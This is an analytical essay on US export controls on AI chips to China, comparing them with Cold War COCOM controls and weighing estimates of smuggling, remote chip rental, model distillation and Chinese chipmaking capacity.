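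The 2022 and 2023 rules rest mainly on military denial, or keeping an adversary's forces weaker. When the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised the 2022 rule in January 2025, it listed the uses it had in mind, including military planning, logistics, radar, jamming and the interception of signals. Each would make Chinese forces somewhat more dangerous, and none depends on being first to a major invention, so an official who thinks this way can count every year of delay as a gain.

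Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule came out. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and a few other fields. By this argument, whether a particular Chinese buyer has links to the army matters little, because any Chinese progress narrows the lead.

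Feith (2026) similarly told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably decide the competition in AI and that export controls were helping to push China's best chips further behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants American AI companies to keep their lead, but he presents it as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation.

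Trump's policy on the H200 is closer to the older approach that Sullivan rejected. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Such a policy would raise the limit as the technology improves and keep China roughly the same distance behind.

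The third argument treats AI as a decisive race. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones in some respects, Amodei said the release made export controls even more important, and that their purpose was to keep democratic countries at the forefront of AI. He wanted to stop China from gaining a "commanding lead" over the rest of the world in AI and other fields, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*.

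*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains why a lead in AI might become permanent. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models. If models could one day build their successors without human help, the first company with such models might improve them too quickly for others to catch up. Rhodium says models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. It also says experts disagree about whether this ability would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

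Amodei's argument changed somewhat in 2026, when he called for limits on the speed of AI development. As Rhodium summarises the connection with export controls, if the most powerful systems are dangerous enough to justify going slowly, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and want to spend six months on safety work. They would still be six months ahead afterwards. But if extra chips let Chinese companies cut the lead to four months, the same safety work would leave the Americans two months behind.

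Amodei had already defended this combination of views in 2025. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the two countries being equally matched. His company also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they would have less reason to buy from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and would keep writing software for American chips. Huang had an obvious interest in this argument too, but Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some officials seem to have accepted a version of it, concluding that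 H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and had received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

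The Chinese government is the main obstacle to Huang's plan. Soon after the United States cleared the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, and state-funded data centres later had to stop using foreign AI chips. Chinese officials now have to approve each H200 purchase. The Soviet Union lobbied hard against COCOM's controls, whereas China is turning away chips that the United States has offered to sell. Chinese leaders may have concluded that it is dangerous to rely on a supplier who can cut them off, and each American reversal gives them more reason to think so.

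Rhodium's scenarios help to show what the dispute is worth. The firm estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

| US policy | China's chip industry grows slowly | China's chip industry grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sells China access to computing power through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

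Strict controls leave a larger gap in both columns. But Huang claims that the controls themselves make China's industry grow faster. If he is entirely right, the choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the gap is about five times either way. The United States would then do better to sell, since it would earn the revenue and could still threaten to cut China off. If instead China's industry will grow at the same speed whatever Washington does, strict controls are better for anyone who wants a large lead. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that its drive for self-reliance no longer depends much on American policy, which weakens Huang's case.

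### What each argument requires

| Argument | Assumption about China | How long the policy must last | Leakage it can tolerate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military denial | Its armed forces would use the chips to become more dangerous | As long as the rivalry lasts | A fair amount, if its forces still get fewer or worse chips | Chinese forces are weaker than they would be under free trade |
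| Largest possible lead | It wants to catch up in advanced technology generally | Indefinitely, without relaxing limits as chips age | Some, if the gap keeps growing | The gap is as wide as possible |
| Decisive race | It is trying to build the decisive system, or would with enough chips | Until one side builds it, or until slowing down is no longer necessary | Very little if the race is close | The United States gets there first, or can afford to go slowly |
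| Dependence | Its companies would keep buying American chips and its government would let them | Sales must continue for as long as the leverage is wanted | Smuggling matters less, because many sales are legal | Chinese developers still rely on American technology |

COCOM's record best supports military denial, because its members agreed on that goal for most of its history. Although the controls leaked, they probably delayed Soviet military technology. Advocates of military denial can reasonably cite that result, but it does not show that controls on China would work as well.

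COCOM's record gives less support to the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. American officials measured COCOM's success in years of lead time, as Sullivan might have. But its members relaxed their limits as computers became common, and America's allies resisted whenever Washington tried to hold back the Soviet economy as a whole. The members cut back the broad embargo of the early 1950s after only a few years. COCOM is therefore not an example of an alliance that held a rival as far back as it could for decades.

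COCOM provides evidence about delaying a rival, but not about how much delay would matter in a decisive race, where whoever is behind at a certain point stays behind. Its members never faced such a point, so COCOM never tested whether controls could hold until then.

The dependence argument has some Cold War support as well. The Soviet Union turned further towards foreign computer technology soon after Washington relaxed some controls in 1967, while France sponsored a domestic computer company partly because it had been refused American machines. But Soviet leaders chose to rely on Western designs, whereas China's leaders are trying to avoid relying on them.

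### If China is not racing

Many supporters of the race argument see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their argument holds only if China is trying to build AGI, or would probably try if it had the chips.

China's treatment of the H200 gives some reason to doubt that Beijing expects a decisive race to end within a few years. A government that expected this would presumably take every good chip it could get, but Beijing has been keeping H200s in Hong Kong. According to CNA, it also wants companies to run models on Chinese chips and save the H200 for training. This looks more like a plan to build an industry over many years.

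There are other explanations. Beijing may fear hidden weaknesses in the chips, a fear that Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links to the requirement to send them through the United States. It may also have thought its companies could rent enough computing power abroad. Companies can race even if their government does not, and DeepSeek's reported request for 200,000 chips suggests that at least one wants to.

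If China is not racing, American companies do not need export controls to reach AGI first, or to slow down without being overtaken. An advocate of the controls can reply that China might start racing later, and that chips sold now would still be useful then. That is a fair argument for caution, but it treats the controls as insurance, whose value depends on how likely China is to change course. China might also stay close behind by copying American methods without trying to lead.

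The case for denying China military uses of AI does not depend on a race to AGI. China's armed forces could use AI to plan operations or sort radar signals even if nobody in Beijing cared about AGI, just as the Soviet Union could use computers to design missiles without believing in a race to build some final computer. Someone who gave up the race argument could still support controls on the military grounds BIS gave in 2022.

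People who support the chip restrictions in order to deny China military technology might have to support narrower ones, though. The Stanford researchers who studied computer controls in 1995 thought a limit made sense only if important military work required machines above it. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips, but some of the uses on BIS's list may need only a modest number once the model is trained. Denial is therefore a good reason to keep large clusters of chips from military users, but a weaker reason to keep Chinese chatbots as far as possible behind American ones.

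### A chip with mostly civilian uses

A critic could object that military denial is a poor rationale for restricting AI chips, even in this narrower form. Most of the Chinese companies that want the chips sell goods, advertising and entertainment. BIS acknowledged in the diffusion rule that AI could improve access to healthcare, education and food. If a control stops a thousand civilian projects to stop one military project, its main effect is to hold back the Chinese economy, whatever its purpose.

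BIS argued in 2022 that, because of China's military-civil fusion, a chip sold to a civilian company may end up serving the army. Events since then give this some support. Washington approved thousands of chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies that allegedly support China's military. A university with close ties to the Chinese army also bought H200s in October 2026, despite being on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times. These cases show that military users can get chips meant for civilians, but not what share of the chips is used for military work. A company's place on the Pentagon's list also does not mean that it uses its H200s for such work.

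COCOM's members had the same problem with general-purpose computers but still restricted their export. They set performance limits, approved most requests for exceptions, and sometimes attached conditions, as they did when Britain sold computers to a Soviet physics institute. The November 2026 rule contains a similar compromise. According to WilmerHale, a data centre may provide Chinese companies with computing power without the new licence if the companies use it only for systems that recommend products or content and the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

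Much more civilian trade is at stake with AI chips than was with computers in the 1970s. In 1976 COCOM's members approved exceptions worth $162 million, very roughly $900 million at today's prices. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in a single quarter. In October 2026 Reuters reported that three Chinese companies had ordered more than $35 billion of a less powerful Nvidia product that the rules allow. Some loss of civilian trade can be worth accepting under a policy of military denial, but a larger loss needs a larger military benefit to justify it.

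The case for denial is also stronger for AI training than for most civilian computing, because an army can copy a general-purpose model that a civilian company has trained. The same model might write advertisements for the company and summarise intercepted messages for the army, without anyone moving a chip. When a Soviet oil ministry used an American computer to study rock formations, the results were of little use to a missile designer, who would have needed time on the computer itself. The civilian objection is therefore strongest for chips used to recommend videos or run an online shop, and weakest for the large clusters used to train general-purpose models, even when a purely civilian company owns them.

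## Does leakage do the same damage to a control on AI chips?

A smuggled AI chip is usually less useful to China than a smuggled machine was to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers could copy a stolen memory tester, and one imported grinder could make bearings for years. A company that trains or serves large AI models needs many thousands of chips at once, so one extra chip hardly helps. The damage depends on how much of China's total computing power comes from leaks. Smugglers seem to have moved enough chips for that share to matter, but the high estimates are more than five times the low ones. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent much the same computing power abroad, apparently legally.

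### A sample or a stock

A sample helps engineers only if their country can manufacture a copy. Chinese engineers did not need smugglers to get samples of Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China probably bought almost 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first restrictions in October 2022. Their difficulty is manufacturing, which more samples would not solve. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that American and allied controls on equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at an older production process.

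Leaks of production equipment still do the kind of damage they did under COCOM. Access to a foreign factory can be as valuable as the equipment itself. The Cipher Brief reports congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, into making about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that Huawei assembles into its AI processors.

Finished chips also lose their value quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A smuggler who brings in the same amount every year therefore supplies a shrinking share of what a competitive AI company needs, whereas one delivery smuggled past COCOM's controls was sometimes all the buyer needed.

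This reasoning works less well for small military users. An intelligence unit that wants to run a trained model may need only a few servers, and a few hundred smuggled chips could supply it without noticeably changing China's total. A leaky control can still hold back a company trying to train the world's best model, but it will not reliably keep chips from such a unit.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

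Large-scale smuggling of AI chips appears to have started after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The policy analyst Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that he knew of no public evidence of it before then, but that he had heard from industry sources that large operations were under way by early 2024.

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a restricted chip from 2022. Counting chips alone can mislead. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought almost 1.5 million of the weaker H20, but they amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. However, this measure ignores memory, so it understates how well the H20 runs trained models.

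The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built a probabilistic model from known smuggling cases (CNAS 2025). Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and used a similar model for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. The analysts gave each range below a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

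| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (chips) | 140,000 | – | – | 20,000 to 800,000 for 2024 |
| ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI made two counts. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters more, because Epoch AI thought that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the diversion. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent.

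Epoch AI made its second estimate by multiplying the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's count of sellers also uses assumptions from CNAS. Epoch AI's two counts include some of the same smuggling cases.

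Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of servers like those in the largest American prosecution, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. That makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible, although customs records can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

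None of these estimates covers 2026, when restricted chips were still reaching Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, for example, mentions Nvidia's recent B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom. But the price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that smugglers were not keeping up with demand.

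### The evidence from court cases

The best-documented cases of leakage are small. In a plea deal, a defendant in the Hao Global case admitted to a scheme involving 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that was sending them on to China, though no court has yet tested the allegation. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China, shipped in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use most of what it bought. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion equals about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total across the alleged cases it lists.

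Another 111,000 come from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, so nine-tenths of the documented total comes from two unproven cases. Epoch AI based the Megaspeed figure on Bloomberg's reporting of a gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number in its data centres. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of those chips had been diverted.

Few facts about Megaspeed are confirmed. The Commerce and Justice departments say that American authorities began investigating it in 2024, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked firms to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods and will normally be refused. The Korea Times'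 *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. On the day of the listing, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive two weeks earlier amid the controversy over Megaspeed.

Inspections do not always catch diversion. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that technology for checking a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and that Nvidia had reportedly developed it. COCOM's officials had no comparable way to track a milling machine after delivery.

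### What share of China's computing power was smuggled?

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Legal purchases from abroad supplied about 460,000 and smuggling 450,000. ChinaTalk put rented computing power at more than a third of the total, or roughly a million. That leaves around 900,000 for chips made by Chinese companies.

The total is uncertain, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second analyst also arrived at 2.8 million by working out how much computing China's AI services need. But he assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips were working at any moment. At 30 per cent his method gives about 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent 5.6 million.

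The next table keeps the legal, rented and domestic chips fixed at ChinaTalk's figures, which add up to 2.35 million, and changes only the number smuggled. The last column supposes that China's computing power doubles every year. Losing half of it would then set China back by 12 months, and losing a share *s* would set it back by

12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) months.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of all computing power | Share of chips inside China | Delay if none had arrived |
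|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 11% | 18% | 2 months |
| 450,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 16% | 25% | 3 months |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 22% | 33% | 4 months |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | 41% | 54% | 9 months |

If the low estimate is right, smuggling weakens the control on finished chips, but the control mostly works. If the high estimate is right, smugglers supplied more than half of the chips in China, and it would be hard to say that the United States was controlling them at all. The control leaks badly under the median estimates but still denies China many chips.

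These delays are probably overestimates, because a company that could not get smuggled chips might have rented some instead. They also measure computing power, and a Chinese developer whose computing power is four months behind does not necessarily have models that are four months behind.

The damage also depends on how the smuggled chips were distributed. Epoch AI points out that 660,000 H100-equivalents was about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025, but no single Chinese company got all the smuggled chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the larger deals that journalists traced through brokers involved 2,400 and 4,800. Many of these chips would be useful for running models or for experiments but could not easily be used together in one large training run. Nobody has published a list of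 the final buyers in the Supermicro case, so larger clusters of smuggled chips may exist.

China's total has grown since. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled share would have fallen from 22 per cent to 14 per cent of the total that October, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. Smugglers would have had to bring in about 350,000 more to keep their share at 22 per cent. They may have done so, since Epoch AI thinks they brought in more than that in 2025.

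### Renting chips instead of importing them

With remote access, a developer in Beijing sends its program and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, whose chips train the model. The developer then downloads the trained model. No chip enters China, so customs inspections can't detect this.

Nearly all of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that renting supplied about a fifth of China's computing power and about a third of its computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100s. The second share is larger because rented chips are in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. On these figures, renting probably helped China's leading AI companies more than smuggling did.

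Governments can reverse leakage through rented chips more easily than leakage through smuggling. A smuggled chip stays in China, whereas the owner of a data centre in Johor can cut off a tenant, and Washington can threaten the owner's supply of new chips. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

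### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the remote-access rule has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The limit also covers companies with a Chinese parent, and companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

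The National Law Review (2026) rates an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

For the newer B300 it is only about 223. The rule adds up all the computing power that such companies can use at one data centre, or across several that operate as a unit. The computer limits of the 1990s applied to individual machines, so buyers could get around them by clustering several together. A limit on the total suits AI better, because a large training run depends on how many chips work together.

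The seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese users unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An operator that later rents to a Chinese company also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue.

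To curb smuggling, the rule requires a licence for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. If the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary, the exporter doesn't need a licence but reports the shipment every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

Chinese companies may still find ways to rent chips. The National Law Review notes that the rule's text covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently rent in Virginia. The exception for systems that recommend products or videos could also be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk says the company is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS will have to check whether those chips are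 used only to recommend videos or also to train models.

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for each additional 10 per cent of China's rented computing power it cuts off. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require cutting off about half. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the United States ends the renting, smuggling and licensed H200 sales, and has 12 times China's computing power in 2027 instead of 6 times. If American capacity is the same in both cases, those three routes would otherwise supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms.

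### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. That support will make it harder for BIS to argue that it already had the power.

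BIS answers that it is still regulating chips. If a data centre starts using its chips for a forbidden purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, which it has long controlled. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The agency also claims that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to supply chips to a data centre mainly used by a Chinese company, and it wants firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable". A court that rejected the controls on computing services might well leave the licences for the five countries in place, since those cover ordinary shipments of chips.

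### Copying the model instead of the chip

A trained model raises the Soviet single-sample problem again, because its weights are a computer file. A thief who copies the file once has the model that tens of thousands of chips were used to train, and can make more copies for almost nothing. Chip controls cannot stop such theft, and the November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

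A developer can also copy another company's model without stealing it, through distillation. It asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Institute for Progress estimated that the American advantage in training computing power, about 16 times China's, would by itself put American models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead was about 6.5 months, and the institute thought distillation explained the difference (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). That would make copying about as valuable to China as the smuggled chips in the worse rows of the table. The 13-month figure is a modeled estimate, though, and Chinese developers' own ingenuity could account for part of the difference. China has rejected the American accusations of improper distillation.

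Copying has two limits. A developer cannot distil a model it has no access to, so a company that relies on copying will tend to follow the leaders. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst, told The Cipher Brief that efficient methods suit such a "fast follower" but cannot replace computing power at the frontier. The developer also needs chips to run the copied model, and it needs a large stock of them to serve millions of people or do thousands of research tasks at once.

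The second limit is the stronger answer to people who think copying makes chip controls pointless. If a Chinese company stole the best American model, it could run far fewer copies of it than its American rival. That would seriously handicap a company competing for customers or using AI to speed up its own research, but it would matter much less to an army that wants one good model for a few hundred analysts.

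## Do the conditions that helped COCOM exist in the case of China?

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, two American political scientists, think the conditions that helped COCOM are mostly absent in China's case. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they argue that export controls tend to expand, let restricted goods through and divide allies. COCOM had all three problems, even though its members shared a military enemy and traded little with it. Lind and Mastanduno consider China a harder target than the Soviet Union because its firms make better use of the technology they obtain, and because America's allies would lose far more by refusing to sell to it.

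Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. Lind and Mastanduno expect any such yard to grow, because civilian and military technology overlap, presidents reach for controls in a crisis, and politicians compete to look tough. After a Chinese spy balloon flew over the United States in 2023, for example, Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace firms. A former Biden official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also finds that the yard has grown and now includes biotechnology and green technology.

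Neither set of controls has grown steadily. COCOM's list more than tripled by 1952, then shrank by more than half by 1958. Washington abandoned the diffusion rule in 2025 and opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, then tightened its rules on rented chips that November. The controls have tightened and loosened with American politics, so an allied government that holds back its own firms one year may see Washington license American firms to sell the next.

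Lind and Mastanduno put less weight on how much technology leaks than on what the buyer can do with it. The Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western equipment but struggled to use it.

### How well can China make its own chips?

China has been much better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that China accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies 80 per cent of its lithium-ion batteries. Chinese manufacturers face foreign competition, which Soviet factories did not. But China's solar industry had open access to foreign knowledge, and drew on Australian research and Californian investment. Advanced chips are a better test of what Chinese firms can do when other countries withhold that knowledge.

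Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern on silicon, out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes time and can spoil the chip. In 2023 it made the processor for a Huawei phone this way, which alarmed many in Washington. The chip belonged to the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC has since reached 2 nanometres, a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area.

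SMIC's method lowers its yield, the share of chips that work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by CNAS that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres was 26 per cent, against 90 per cent for TSMC. At those rates, SMIC would have to start about 3,460 chips to get as many working ones as TSMC gets from 1,000. The market research firm TrendForce puts the yields of SMIC's newer processes at around 20 per cent.

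Epoch AI estimates what this means for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre on the newest process used | 113 million | 224 million |

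Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much total computing power because each chip is much slower.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese firms can supply, and the remaining 510,000 or so use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

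Chinese manufacturers are trying to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, the largest, has begun making a generation that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese firm can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. If Huawei had only Chinese supplies, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

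These gaps are close to the Soviet ones. In 1985 the CIA estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least the end of this decade. The CIA suspected that Soviet factories made 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than Western and Japanese firms. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and would make nearly 200 times as much if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet figure is for chips, the Huawei figure is for computing power, and Huawei is only part of the Chinese industry. Still, China is not yet much closer to the best chips than the Soviet Union was, despite its stronger economy.

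Supporters of the controls attribute much of China's lag in chips to them. Feith says that China's chips are falling further behind "thanks in significant part" to American and allied restrictions. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, argued in October 2025 that Huawei's own plans showed it had stalled. He said it was probably stuck at 7 nanometres and would have to find harder ways to improve its chips.

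China does better when it can make up for weak chips with large numbers of them. Huawei's newest system is designed to link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. However, any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, which is not true of Huawei's system. According to Heffernan, a Chinese machine called LineShine tops the November 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. That ranking is a poor guide to AI work, but it is relevant to the comparison with COCOM, which probably held the Soviet Union back most in fast scientific computers.

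China may also be finding ways around the shortage of equipment. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* relays a Reuters report that a second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, has reached SMIC's 7-nanometre generation. In July 2026 Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* mentioned a report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describe the machines as DUV, so they would help China build more factories without ASML but would not replace EUV. But Heffernan notes that a similar Chinese machine announced in 2023 has never been put to use.

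Chinese AI developers are much closer to the leaders than Chinese chipmakers are. Mint puts their models only around six months behind American ones. But the best Chinese models still depend heavily on foreign chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips therefore hurt some developers quickly. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next model is late and may slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that China's overall lag could grow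 to nine months, partly because American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation.

The case for controls that must last for decades is weaker for China than it was under COCOM. Chinese firms can spend and learn in ways that Soviet factories could not, and more of them will probably master the steps in chipmaking they still lack. This weakens the case for controls over the next few years much less, because China still can't make enough good memory or print the most advanced chips.

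### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Lind and Mastanduno even suggest that the controls may be helping China, because developers who cannot get enough chips learn to write more efficient programs. That adds to Jensen Huang's argument that the controls push customers to Chinese chipmakers.

The Chinese government wanted self-reliance in chips before the United States imposed its controls. Kwang and Lee point out that Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 plan, which covered semiconductors, in 2015, four years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei and seven years before it restricted the whole Chinese chip industry. The controls may still have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which could previously ignore the plan and buy the best foreign chips.

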